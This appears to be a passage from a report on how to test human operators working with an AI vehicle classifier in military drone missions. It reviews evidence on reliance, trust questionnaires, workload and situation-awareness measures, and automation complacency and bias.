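*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier one. The figures below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the combination did better.

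| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination against the better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

So AI usually helped people, but on average the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, would have outperformed the team. That is a demanding standard for a team to meet, and choosing the better performer after seeing the scores slightly inflates that performer's score. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis included the AI's performance alone, so most of those studies couldn't have detected a team that did worse than its AI.

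The 2024 average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination scored 0.54 below it. In one set of experiments with the same design, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. On the reviews, people alone scored 55% and the combination 69%. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, team testing is most needed when a classifier outperforms its operators.

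Results also varied by type of task. There was a loss of 0.27 when the task was to choose among fixed options, as the drone operator does, and a gain of 0.19 when it was to create open-ended content, though the gain wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Dividing the work looks promising, but the evidence is limited. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate subtasks in advance. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with better results on both comparisons, but this finding was exploratory and may reflect other features of those studies. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the human audits covered only 30 papers at each stage.

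These averages don't apply directly to a military unit, because results varied enormously between experiments and few of the experiments resembled a mission. The 2024 analysis also excluded tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone, such as one analyst covering forty video feeds, where an aid might be most valuable. Practice with feedback could also change the results, but Mishra and colleagues, for instance, never told participants whether their decisions were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that experiments should test how people learn to work with AI, which would make them more like the work of a trained crew.

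### When component tests are enough

Developers have good practical reasons to concentrate on testing the components. They can run thousands of images overnight and repeat the same test after every software update. Operators are scarce, and they remember the images from last time. They also see few errors, since a classifier that is 95% accurate will get only about ten of 200 labels wrong. If an operator catches five of those ten, the true catch rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 80%. Testers can plant more errors, but Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a system's failure rate makes operators distrust it, so operators in the test may be more watchful than those in service.

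Component tests are still necessary. If a team scores 78.5% and the classifier's accuracy is unknown, nobody can tell whether to fix the classifier or the way operators use it.

A more radical objection is that people worsen the results of very accurate aids. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* cites a study of lung scans in which experienced radiologists were about 60% accurate and the AI 80%, and radiologists using the AI did worse than the AI alone. The article explains that people who carry responsibility feel they must contribute something, and that they underestimate how good the aid is. *'Let the AI do it'* (Stassis, 2026) reports that former US Air Force secretary Frank Kendall said in July 2026 that machines can outperform human operators in some instances.

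Experiments support the worry about under-reliance. In *The effect of known decision support reliability*, some participants were told that their aid was 100%, 90% or 80% reliable, and others were not told its reliability. Only those with the 100% aid followed it systematically. Every other group made less accurate decisions than the aid did. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, participants used aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful, which suggests disuse. This complicates the account of declining checks, but disuse and declining checks can occur together. The operator in the first worked example rejected too many right labels and caught too few wrong ones.

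If a classifier is 99% accurate in the field, an operator makes its reports more accurate only by rejecting wrong labels at more than 99 times the rate of right ones. Few operators can do that, so less intervention will usually mean more accurate reports. The argument is weaker if the accuracy comes from a test set unlike the battlefield, or if some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose 95% of "hostile" labels are right, and the operator rejects 10% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. In every thousand "hostile" labels, the operator wrongly clears 95 hostile vehicles and saves 20 that aren't hostile, so accuracy falls from 95% to 87.5%. But the operator is still worth having if attacking a vehicle that isn't hostile is ten times as bad as letting a hostile one go.

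A program can therefore use component tests to compare versions of a classifier, find faults, and judge a system that acts too fast for anyone to intervene. Component tests alone can't show that an operator helps, or that removing the operator would help, because both claims depend on the operator's rejection rates. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents in companies, treats the human reviewer's success rate as something to measure or openly assume, and qualifies the person and the AI together. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* gives a reason not to rely on one average score, since frequent small gains can hide a rare catastrophe. The article recommends Joint Activity Testing, which measures how people perform on increasingly difficult cases when the AI does well, moderately and badly.

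## How trust, reliance, workload and situation awareness are measured

Testers first need to measure how often operators accept correct labels and reject wrong ones, but those rates don't show why operators behave that way. An operator who accepts ten wrong labels may trust the classifier too much or may not have time to check them, and a briefing on the classifier's faults would help only in the first case. Testers also measure trust, workload and situation awareness, often by asking operators to rate their own.

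### Counting reliance

The easiest measure to collect is the agreement rate, which a tester can compute from the system's log:

agreement rate = final labels that match the aid's ÷ all labels

The switching rate counts only disagreements, so the operator has to record a label before seeing the aid's:

switching rate = changes to the aid's label ÷ first labels that differed from the aid's

Suppose an operator labels 200 vehicles as hostile or not hostile, and the classifier is right about 180 of them.

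| | Operator's first label is right | Operator's first label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier is right** | 150 vehicles, no change | 30 vehicles, operator switches on 18 |
| **Classifier is wrong** | 10 vehicles, operator switches on 6 | 10 vehicles, no change |

The final labels match the classifier's on 184 vehicles, an agreement rate of 92%. But the operator had already agreed on 160 of them. On the 40 disagreements the operator switched 24 times, a switching rate of 60%. Neither figure shows whether the operator switched at the right times, which takes two more rates:

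correct switching = changes from a wrong label to the aid's right one ÷ cases where only the aid was right = 18/30 = 60%

correct self-reliance = right labels kept ÷ cases where only the operator was right = 4/10 = 40%

When this operator and the classifier disagree, the operator keeps their own label 40% of the time and switches to the classifier's 60% of the time, whether the classifier is right or wrong. The operator's accuracy still rises from 80% to 86% because the classifier is right in most disagreements, but the classifier alone would have scored 90%.

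If the operator doesn't record a first label, the tester can still calculate the two rates in the earlier formula for team accuracy. The rate of correctly accepting the aid, *x*, is 168/180, or 93%. The rate of correctly overriding it, *y*, is 4/20, or 20%.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting blips on radar, separates an operator's ability to recognise wrong labels from his or her general willingness to reject labels. It treats a wrong label as the signal, so *y* is the hit rate and 1 − *x* is the false-alarm rate:

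*d′* = *z*(*y*) − *z*(1 − *x*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*y*) + *z*(1 − *x*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A *d′* of zero means the operator can't tell wrong labels from right ones, and a higher *c* means an operator more reluctant to reject any label.

The operator who rejected 20% of wrong labels and 15% of right ones has a *d′* of 0.19 and a *c* of 0.94. If the operator rejects 40% of wrong labels and 33% of right ones after a briefing on the classifier's faults, they catch twice as many errors, but *d′* is still 0.19 and *c* falls to 0.35. With a classifier that is 90% accurate, the team's accuracy falls from 78.5% to 64.3%.

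These formulas don't work when an operator never rejects a label, because *z*(0) is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. With 10 wrong labels and 90 right ones, this gives an operator who rejected none of them a *d′* of about 0.85, only because the totals are unequal. Testers should therefore report the raw counts as well.

### The forced-use problem

Operational tests usually require crews to use the system, since the purpose of the test is to evaluate it. Crews can still reject a classifier's individual labels, so testers can measure *x* and *y*, but they can't observe whether a crew would have chosen to switch the classifier on. Disuse is therefore hidden, because a crew that would leave the classifier off in service is logged as having used it on every mission.

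One solution is to let participants choose whether to use the automation. *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) describes an experiment that did this at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centres. The 294 online participants sorted pictures of bullets and empty casings with an automated "Helper", which was 90% accurate for about half of them and 60% accurate for the rest. In the first phase, Helper announced where it would send each item, and participants could let it proceed or press a key to sort the item themselves after a one-second delay. In the second phase, they chose before each block of four items whether to use Helper or sort by hand, and the penalty for a mistake varied from 1 point to 100. The share who chose to sort by hand was 56% when the penalty was 1 point and 66% when it was 100.

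A military test could similarly let crews switch the classifier on and off, and record when they do. The crews must be free to choose, which they won't be if the commander expects to see the new system in use. Even then, as Porter and Fealing note, people may use an aid out of boredom or because the task is too strenuous to do alone.

Optional use also makes it harder to tell whether the aid helps. If operators switch the classifier on mainly for difficult vehicles, their accuracy with it may look poor even though it improves their performance on every one. Matched trials avoid this problem. The tester prepares two equally difficult sets of scenarios, and each crew completes one with the classifier and the other without it. Half the crews start with the classifier, and the tester varies which set is used with it. The benefit is each crew's accuracy with the classifier minus its accuracy without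 it. A program with enough time could run these assigned missions first and optional-use missions afterwards.

An accurate classifier makes few mistakes in either design, so testers may need to plant wrong labels. They mislabel some vehicles whose identity they know, display the labels as real errors would appear, and record whether and how quickly the operator rejects each one. They also need correct labels on vehicles that are equally hard to identify, because otherwise an operator who rejects every label on a blurred image would score well.

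The mix of planted errors affects the result. Suppose testers plant 20 errors in daylight scenes and 20 at dusk, and operators catch 90% of the first group and 30% of the second. The simple average is 60%. If 80% of the classifier's errors in service happen at dusk, the expected catch rate is

(0.2 × 90%) + (0.8 × 30%) = 42%.

The National Academies want every AI system to have an incident repository in which users and supervisors record erroneous or unexpected behaviour. Testers could use it to find realistic errors to plant and to estimate roughly how common each kind is, though it would omit errors that nobody noticed.

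Seeding can extend beyond single labels. The National Academies describe a method in which researchers disturb a simulated mission and measure the people and machines before, during and after. For the drone team, the disturbance might be a lost data link or a classifier that suddenly fails on one type of vehicle.

### Trust questionnaires

Observing voluntary reliance takes so much effort that many tests use a trust questionnaire instead. In *Developing AI Trust*, Razin and Alexander (2024) count more than 60 for automation, robots and computers, and how well researchers have established their validity varies widely. Some produce a single score that shows whether a person trusts the system, while others measure parts of trust separately, which helps to explain why the person does or doesn't trust it. Short questionnaires suit repeated use during a task, and long ones are better before and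 after missions.

IDA researchers created the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) for the defence community. The operator rates nine statements from 1 to 7. Four are about the operator's understanding of what the system should do, its limits, its capabilities and how it carries out tasks. The other five are about performance: whether the system helps the operator reach their goals, performs consistently, works as it should, gives information the operator is comfortable relying on, and rarely surprises the operator. The tester calculates a score for each group and an overall score.

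TOAST's developers validated it on military-affiliated and civilian samples. The answers fell into the two expected groups, and TOAST scores predicted scores on related measures. This is good evidence that the questionnaire measures a coherent attitude, but it doesn't show that the attitude predicts what people do.

Porter and Fealing tested that link by giving participants TOAST three times. The final score had essentially no correlation with reliance (*r* = −0.03). However, they measured reliance as the slope of each person's choices, meaning how sharply the person moved towards manual sorting as the penalty rose. Someone who always used Helper and someone who never did would both have a slope of zero. The result therefore doesn't rule out a link between TOAST and how much people rely on an aid overall.

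Trust scores responded to the quality of the aid. After the first phase, they fell among people whose Helper was 60% accurate but not among those whose Helper was 90% accurate. In the second phase, participants had to commit to Helper for four items at a time, often with larger penalties than before. After that phase, scores fell in both groups, although neither Helper had become less accurate. Trust scores from two tests are therefore hard to compare unless both let people use the aid in the same way.

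TOAST's items on understanding measure only what operators believe they understand. An operator can give the top rating for knowing a classifier's limits and still not know that it fails on trucks under trees. Wording can also cause errors. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, cite research in which people defined the words in trust questionnaires differently and found some questions ambiguous. They suggest that testers give everyone the same briefing and define the terms first.

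### Calibration as a target

Razin and Alexander argue that testers should aim for calibrated trust rather than maximum trust, which vendors have an interest in encouraging. But checking calibration means comparing trust with performance, and there is no accepted way to convert between, for example, a score of 5.4 on the TOAST trust questionnaire and an accuracy of 90%. Benk and Sokol point out that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow the AI's advice. Such a count is evidence about reliance, and calling it trust adds no information.

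Benk and Sokol also object that these studies look at isolated recommendations, while people often choose a strategy in advance. A drone operator might make it a rule to ask for a second pass over every truck at dusk, whatever the label. Scoring each label separately would make some of these requests look like needless distrust, even if the rule is a good one. They add that an AI system may change its user's goals or preferences, and with them the standard for judging whether the user should have trusted it. Defining good reliance with decision theory doesn't answer their basic objection, because it also requires settled goals.

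Webb and Hunt propose a different target, "good enough" trust. They argue that the amount of trust a team needs changes during a mission and is higher in a morally sensitive situation than in a routine search. When trust is too low for the task, the team can build it up or reduce the amount it needs by giving a person more control. *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed* (Lee, 2025) presents "responsivity" as a more contextual measure, with questions written for the particular machine and task. It is meant to assess quickly how well an AI system supports people's work. The evidence so far is thin. In a pilot, scores were higher in the condition meant to be more responsive, but some participants seemed to have copied and pasted their answers.

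When the task is only to identify vehicles, testers can use the rates *x* and *y* and how serious each kind of mistake is, without deciding what the right level of trust would be. Judging whether trust is "good enough" also requires a standard, which testers can base on the same information for this task.

### Workload

Hart and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center developed the Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), the best-known workload questionnaire. The operator rates six sources of load after a mission or part of one, on scales with 20 divisions that convert to scores from 0 to 100. The operator also sees the 15 possible pairs of sources and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times that the operator picks a source, from 0 to 5, is its weight. The overall score is

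workload = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15.

A drone operator's answers might look like this:

| Source | Rating | Weight | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance (high means poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| **Total** | | **15** | **990** |

The weighted score is 990/15 = 66. Many researchers skip the comparisons and average the six ratings, which would give 52 here, so testers shouldn't compare a weighted score with an unweighted one. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) reports that in 29 studies that tried both, unweighted scoring was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) finds that the full version adds information about the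 individual and proposes a more compact set of comparisons to save time.

The six ratings can reveal changes that the total hides. If the classifier cut this operator's mental demand by 20 points but raised the effort and performance ratings by 20 points each, the total would still be 66. NASA's *Cognitive Workload* (2023) warns that serious usability problems often cause high ratings, so high ratings don't necessarily mean that the mission itself is too demanding.

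Operators can also give their ratings later, so that testers don't have to interrupt a busy crew. NASA's manual for the index cites helicopter and supervisory-control simulations in which ratings made while watching a replay correlated highly with ratings made at the time.

Hart describes several limits. A hard mission can affect the ratings of the next one, and some people use only part of each scale. There is also no agreed "redline" above which workload is too high, so a score of 66 can't show that an operator is overloaded. A tester can, however, compare it with the same operator's score on a matched mission without the classifier. Performance doesn't always reflect workload, since an operator may do well but end up exhausted. People watching for rare events can also report very high workload even though the task looks undemanding.

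The Bedford and Modified Cooper-Harper scales are quicker. For each, the operator answers a few yes-or-no questions to reach a single rating from 1 to 10. Bedford ratings depend on spare capacity, the attention the pilot has left for other tasks. CDAO's framework recommends against using either scale to test AI-enabled systems. Both scales also rank workload in steps that may not be equal, so averages are hard to interpret. A single rating doesn't show what caused the workload.

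Supporters of these scales point to their record in aviation. Roscoe, who described the Bedford scale's origins, thought reports by experienced test pilots were probably the most reliable way to assess workload in flight. He accepted that such reports can be biased, and researchers at Bedford had supplemented them with heart-rate recordings for more than fifteen years. In an article on certifying AI systems for aircraft, Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) described the Bedford scale and the original Cooper-Harper scale, which rates how an aircraft handles, as well established and accepted by industry. The case for these scales is strongest for test pilots, who have learned to rate consistently and have to judge whether an aircraft is acceptable. It is weaker for ordinary operators, because testers need to know whether an operator's workload came from the mission or from checking labels.

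Secondary tasks measure an operator's spare capacity without asking for an opinion. For example, if pressing a button when a light comes on takes the operator 0.5 seconds on its own, 0.9 during an unaided search and 0.7 with the classifier, the classifier appears to have freed some attention. *Workload (OGHFA BN)* notes that the extra task must be demanding enough to reflect spare capacity, and that it may interfere with the main one. Answering routine radio calls is less artificial, because operators already do it. An operator who uses the time freed by an AI aid to check labels more carefully will be no faster at the button, even though the team has improved.

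Physiological measures include heart rate, pupil size and electrical activity in the brain. Evaluators can record them throughout a mission without interrupting it. But heart rate also rises with heat, exertion and fear, and pupils respond to screen brightness, so these signals are hard to interpret without a matched mission for comparison.

Different measures of workload often disagree. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* argues that measurement problems don't fully explain this, and questions whether workload is a single thing. One practical solution it considers is to choose a measure because it predicts an outcome that matters. For the drone team, that outcome could be the share of wrong labels that operators miss.

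### Situation awareness

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what operators know during a simulated mission. The tester freezes the simulation at a moment the operator can't predict and blanks the screens. The operator then answers questions from memory, such as where the hostile vehicles are, which one threatens the convoy and where it will be in two minutes. The score for each question is the percentage of answers that match the simulation's record.

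SAGAT needs a simulation that can be paused and a known correct answer to each question, which rules it out for most live exercises. It also depends on memory. An operator may choose not to memorize a detail because it takes only a second to look up on the display, and SAGAT would count that detail as missing.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the operator answers questions while the mission keeps running and the displays stay visible. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts the question when ready. The time taken to accept indicates workload, and the time taken to answer correctly indicates situation awareness, on the assumption that people who understand the situation either know the answer or know where to look. However, the questions add work and give hints. An operator asked about the northern road, for example, will probably look at it and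 may notice a wrong label they would otherwise have missed.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a questionnaire that operators fill in after the mission. In the full version they rate ten items from 1 to 7. Three are about demands on attention (*D*), four about the supply of attention (*S*) and three about understanding (*U*). The score is

SART = *U* − (*D* − *S*).

An operator with totals of 15 for understanding, 14 for demand and 18 for supply has a SART score of 15 − (14 − 18) = 19. SART takes few resources and works in live exercises, but it measures only perceived awareness. An operator who never noticed a truck behind the trees won't lower the rating for missing it, and may score as high as one who saw everything. Two of the three parts, demand and supply, concern attention, so the score overlaps with workload. Hart found studies in which workload and situation awareness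 correlated positively, negatively or not at all, so a measure of one can't replace a measure of the other.

Self-ratings are more useful alongside an objective test. An operator who scores high on SART but answers few SAGAT questions correctly is overconfident and probably won't ask for help. With an AI aid, the SAGAT questions should also cover the aid's status, such as which part of the road the classifier has not yet searched.

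### Linking the measures

Razin and Alexander recommend combining surveys with behavioural and physiological measures, to find out whether people consciously trust a system and whether they act as if they do. The measures must come from the same person on the same mission. Suppose one operator gives the classifier a trust score of 6.5 and catches 20% of its errors, while another gives it 3.5 and catches 80%. The averages are 5 and 50%, which suggest moderate trust and moderate checking. A tester needs the linked records to see that the operator who trusts the classifier more is missing most of its errors. Two operators are too few to establish a pattern, but if the surveys are anonymous and the logs are pooled, a tester couldn't find one even with two hundred operators.

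Interviews help explain the numbers. For example, an operator might have high trust and low workload but still reject many correct labels. If an interviewer replays one of those rejections and asks "What were you looking at here?", the operator might explain that the unit requires a second look at any vehicle near a school. In that case, the operator rejected the label because of the rule, not because they distrusted the classifier. The interviewer needs the log to know which moments to replay, and an operator asked about the mission in general may not remember them.

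Each operator needs a code number that appears on every survey, log and interview, and all recordings need a common clock. Service members may be less candid about ignoring a new system if their commander can see their answers, so the testers should keep the list that matches codes to names.

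## Experiments on trust over time: first failures, complacency and training

Linked records from one mission show only how an operator used the classifier that day. The same operator may study every label in the first week and barely look at them by the sixth month, or may give up on the classifier after one bad mistake. Laboratory experiments that follow people through repeated use of an aid have found evidence that checking can decline while the aid performs steadily, and that a single error people notice can sharply reduce their trust and make them check more carefully for hours.

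### How complacency develops

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people run a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either low or high, while for the rest the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the automation's failures than people with changing reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability changed.

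A convenient test of the drone classifier could easily hide this effect. Operators whose only task is to watch the classifier will probably watch it well. They may also stay alert if the testers save time by switching between desert, town and dusk every ten minutes. In service, the same people may watch one stretch of road for hours while answering the radio. Complacency is also not necessarily confined to excellent aids, since the constant-reliability condition included automation that missed many malfunctions.

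Repeated failures remind people that an aid is fallible, so an experiment with many failures might understate complacency. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, used only one failure in a 30-minute session. More people caught it when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, both on a simple task and on a complex task combined with other work. People who had only the complex task caught it equally well early and late. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had participants look for a single failure over three sessions while they flew by hand and monitored several simulated aircraft displays.

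Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain complacency mainly through attention. In their account, a busy operator shifts attention from the task the automation seems to be handling to the tasks that still need doing by hand. They trace automation bias partly to similar shifts of attention.

Parasuraman and Manzey report complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts, and automation bias in teams as well as individuals. They conclude that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Experts may be less prone to these problems than novices, but a program still needs to test experienced crews for them.

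### Looking without noticing

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that counting how often operators open an image isn't enough to detect complacency, because people can be complacent even when they look. They had 56 engineering students supervise a space capsule's simulated life-support system. When a fault set off an alarm, the students had to identify the cause and order the right repair. An aid proposed a diagnosis to 42 of them, and the other 14 worked unaided. To check most diagnoses, a student had to click on two to four specific readings, each of which appeared for ten seconds.

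The students learned the system in a 4.5-hour session and passed a test on it. Before the experiment began, Manzey and colleagues told those with the aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check its diagnoses. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses over two hours, followed by a wrong one. Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis, whereas only one of the 14 unaided students misdiagnosed the same fault. While the aid was working, though, the aided students diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with about 91% for the unaided group, and worked faster.

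Over the two hours, the students looked at less of the optional evidence, but they kept opening about 93.5% of the readings they needed to verify each diagnosis. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Students who caught the error had spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it had not. Manzey and colleagues suspected a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people check the readings without taking in what is on the screen.

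They tested this idea in another experiment, with 88 students. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the student answered questions about the readings. Of the 11 students who accepted it, six hadn't opened everything they needed. The other five had, but four couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the flow had been much lower. Only one of the 11 knew about all the contradictory evidence and followed the aid anyway. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

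Four people are too few to establish how common this kind of error is, but a log showing that a drone operator zoomed in on every vehicle doesn't prove that the operator checked the labels. Testers can compare how long operators look at wrongly and correctly labelled vehicles. They can also stop some simulated missions just after a wrong label and ask the operator what the vehicle looked like.

### After the first failure

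People often trust a new aid before they have much evidence about it. The students in the life-support experiments gave the aid fairly high trust ratings after training, when it had made no mistakes. Apparent distrust of new technology in a trial may therefore be a reaction to an early error.

In the experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues also varied what happened before the final error. Half the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start. All the students then received either 5 correct diagnoses over half an hour or 20 over two hours, and then the final wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that last diagnosis.

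| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| **No earlier error** | 6 of 22 (27%) | 3 of 22 (14%) |
| **Error at the start** | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 (9%) |

Combining the columns, 20% of students without the early error followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those with it.

Among the students who worked for two hours, the early error sharply reduced trust, which was still low half an hour and five correct diagnoses later. Manzey and colleagues estimate that trust needed about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from the error, but this is rough because they collected ratings only between half-hour blocks. Even then, trust never reached the level of the students who had seen no early error. The later error reduced trust again, but by less than the first.

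Students who had met the early error checked more than the others. They opened 97.4% of the necessary readings over the two hours, compared with 92.0%, and the gap didn't close as their trust recovered. This fits Lee and See's view that trust guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it. A tester who used only a trust survey would have concluded that the early error was wearing off, when it was still affecting how carefully people checked.

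The recovery figure is hard to apply to another aid because the number of correct diagnoses and the time spent working rose together. A drone operator who reviews a label every 30 seconds would see 20 correct labels in ten minutes rather than two hours. If recovery depends on the number of correct outputs, the aid's accuracy limits it. A classifier that is 95% accurate gives an average of 19 correct labels between errors, so an operator who noticed every error might never fully regain trust. At 99% accuracy the average is 99, so trust could recover well before the next error and checking could decline.

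Distrust was useful in the life-support simulation because students who doubted a wrong diagnosis could open readings that clearly contradicted it. Such evidence isn't always available. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) reported three studies in which people viewed slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and judged whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer. Participants first considered the aid trustworthy, but after they saw it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids. Someone who doubts the aid's answer in this task can only look at the same slide again, so distrust may lead them to reject good advice.

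An aid also seems to lose more trust when it fails on something that people find easy. If the drone classifier labels an obvious school bus as a tank, operators may reasonably doubt that it can identify anything harder. That inference may be wrong, because a machine can fail on easy images and still do well on difficult ones.

Trust repair means restoring trust after such damage, and the slide studies show why testers shouldn't treat a higher trust score as success. Dzindolet and colleagues found that telling people why the aid might err increased their trust in it and their reliance on it, even when the trust wasn't warranted. For example, if a briefing says that the classifier makes more mistakes in shadow, some operators may also excuse its mistakes in full sunlight. To judge a repair, testers need to measure how often operators accept right labels and how often they reject wrong ones,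 before and after the briefing. A good repair raises the acceptance rate for right labels without lowering the rejection rate for wrong ones.

Webb and Hunt recommend that teams not only repair trust but also reduce it when a robot's capabilities are becoming a poor match for the task. They point out that trust can drift as distance from the robot or awareness of the situation changes, even when nothing has gone wrong. A test that measures trust only after failures would miss this drift.

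### Training people with failures

The early error in the life-support experiment in effect gave participants brief training in checking the aid. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had already studied such training in 2008, in a similar simulation that exposed some trainees to failures of the aid. As Manzey and colleagues describe the results, people who had never experienced a failure were more inclined to accept the aid's diagnoses without verifying them properly.

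Experiencing an aid's failures seems to work better than being warned about them. All the students in the later experiments knew the aid could be wrong and had been told to check it, yet many still followed the wrong diagnosis. This benefit can be reconciled with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training can't prevent automation bias if exposure to failures reduces the bias without eliminating it. The results suggest this, since 2 of 44 students followed a second wrong diagnosis.

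The size of the benefit is uncertain. In the 2008 training study, 21% of people followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 75% in another study from the same research group. This difference is too large for a program to apply a rate from this work to its own crews. The evidence that exposure encourages checking is more dependable than any estimate of how many errors it will prevent.

In the experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how long they took to order a repair, although students exposed to the early error opened more of the necessary readings. Only two of the exposed students followed the final wrong diagnosis, too few to show whether exposure reduces looking at readings without noticing what they show. The study also didn't measure whether exposed students rejected more correct diagnoses, which is a risk of training people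 to doubt an aid. The benefit had to last only two hours, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would last for months in a military unit that trains once a year.

The failures used in training probably matter as well. A drone operator who has seen the classifier mislabel trucks under trees may learn to check more carefully only around trees. Trainers could vary the errors, and testers could then include a kind that the training left out. If operators catch the familiar errors but miss the new kind, they have learned to spot specific errors rather than to check the classifier's output in general.

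Webb and Hunt recommend explaining before a mission how a robot makes decisions and where it may fail. They say it is still unclear whether this works best hours, days or weeks beforehand. Some teams have no time for it. Emergency workers may have to use an unfamiliar robot alongside people they have just met, and their provisional "swift trust" can rest on little more than their experience of the organisation that supplied the robot. Results from a crew that has trained with the classifier for a month don't apply to a unit that receives it the night before a mission.

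Another remedy is to shift tasks between the operator and the automation during the work. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Monitoring improved whether a model or the operator's own performance determined the shifts. The drone system might, for example, withhold its labels for ten minutes in each hour, or whenever the operator starts approving them unusually fast. This would reduce speed somewhat, but it might also slow the loss of manual skill.

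### Whether newer AI changes the pattern

Most of these experiments used simulated aids whose errors the researchers chose in advance. The results are therefore about how people respond to right and wrong advice, and don't obviously depend on old technology.

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, tested a situation much closer to the drone example. One of the researchers works at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Participants did a drone surveillance task in virtual reality, made harder by low light, while an AI cue pointed them towards an answer. They were right about 84% of the time overall, but only 43.5% when the cue was wrong. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the wrong cues evidently misled participants.

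Adding more people didn't help. Baker and colleagues combined individual answers into simulated teams of eight that decided by majority vote. These teams were right 99.0% of the time when the cue was right and 42.6% of the time when it was wrong. Voting normally improves accuracy because different people make different mistakes, but here the same cue had misled most of them. Confidence ratings were of limited use because they were only weakly related to accuracy when the cue was wrong (*r* = 0.16). Weighting the votes by brain activity recorded before each response raised accuracy to 68.3%, still well below the best individual's 82.6%.

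The older finding that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals therefore holds in this newer setting. But the experiment compared correct and incorrect cues rather than early and late use, so it doesn't show whether participants checked less as sessions went on or how their trust recovered after an error.

The evidence that older patterns hold for language models is more indirect. Webb and Hunt cite a 2023 experiment in which what people were told beforehand about a chatbot affected how trustworthy they thought it was. That resembles the effect of explanations on people searching for camouflaged soldiers. The people in *Looks Fine to Me* who unknowingly stopped checking resemble the complacent participants in the older experiments. Neither study measured the same people's checking over weeks or months.

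The problem may well be worse with language models. Even in the life-support simulation, students completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults but 91.1% for the most complex. To check a model's summary of twenty intelligence reports, an analyst may have to read all twenty, which removes most of the summary's benefit. Suppliers also update these models often, so an analyst who has learned where one version fails may look for the wrong errors in the next.

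### How long a test should run

Manzey and colleagues say that effects of this kind usually develop over months and years in real work, while a laboratory has to simulate them in a few hours. Their data show no growth in complacency between half an hour and two hours. The share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis was lower after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5, though the difference was not statistically significant. It is reasonable to expect complacency to grow over months, because people who skip checks without bad consequences have a reason to skip more, but these experiments did not measure such growth.

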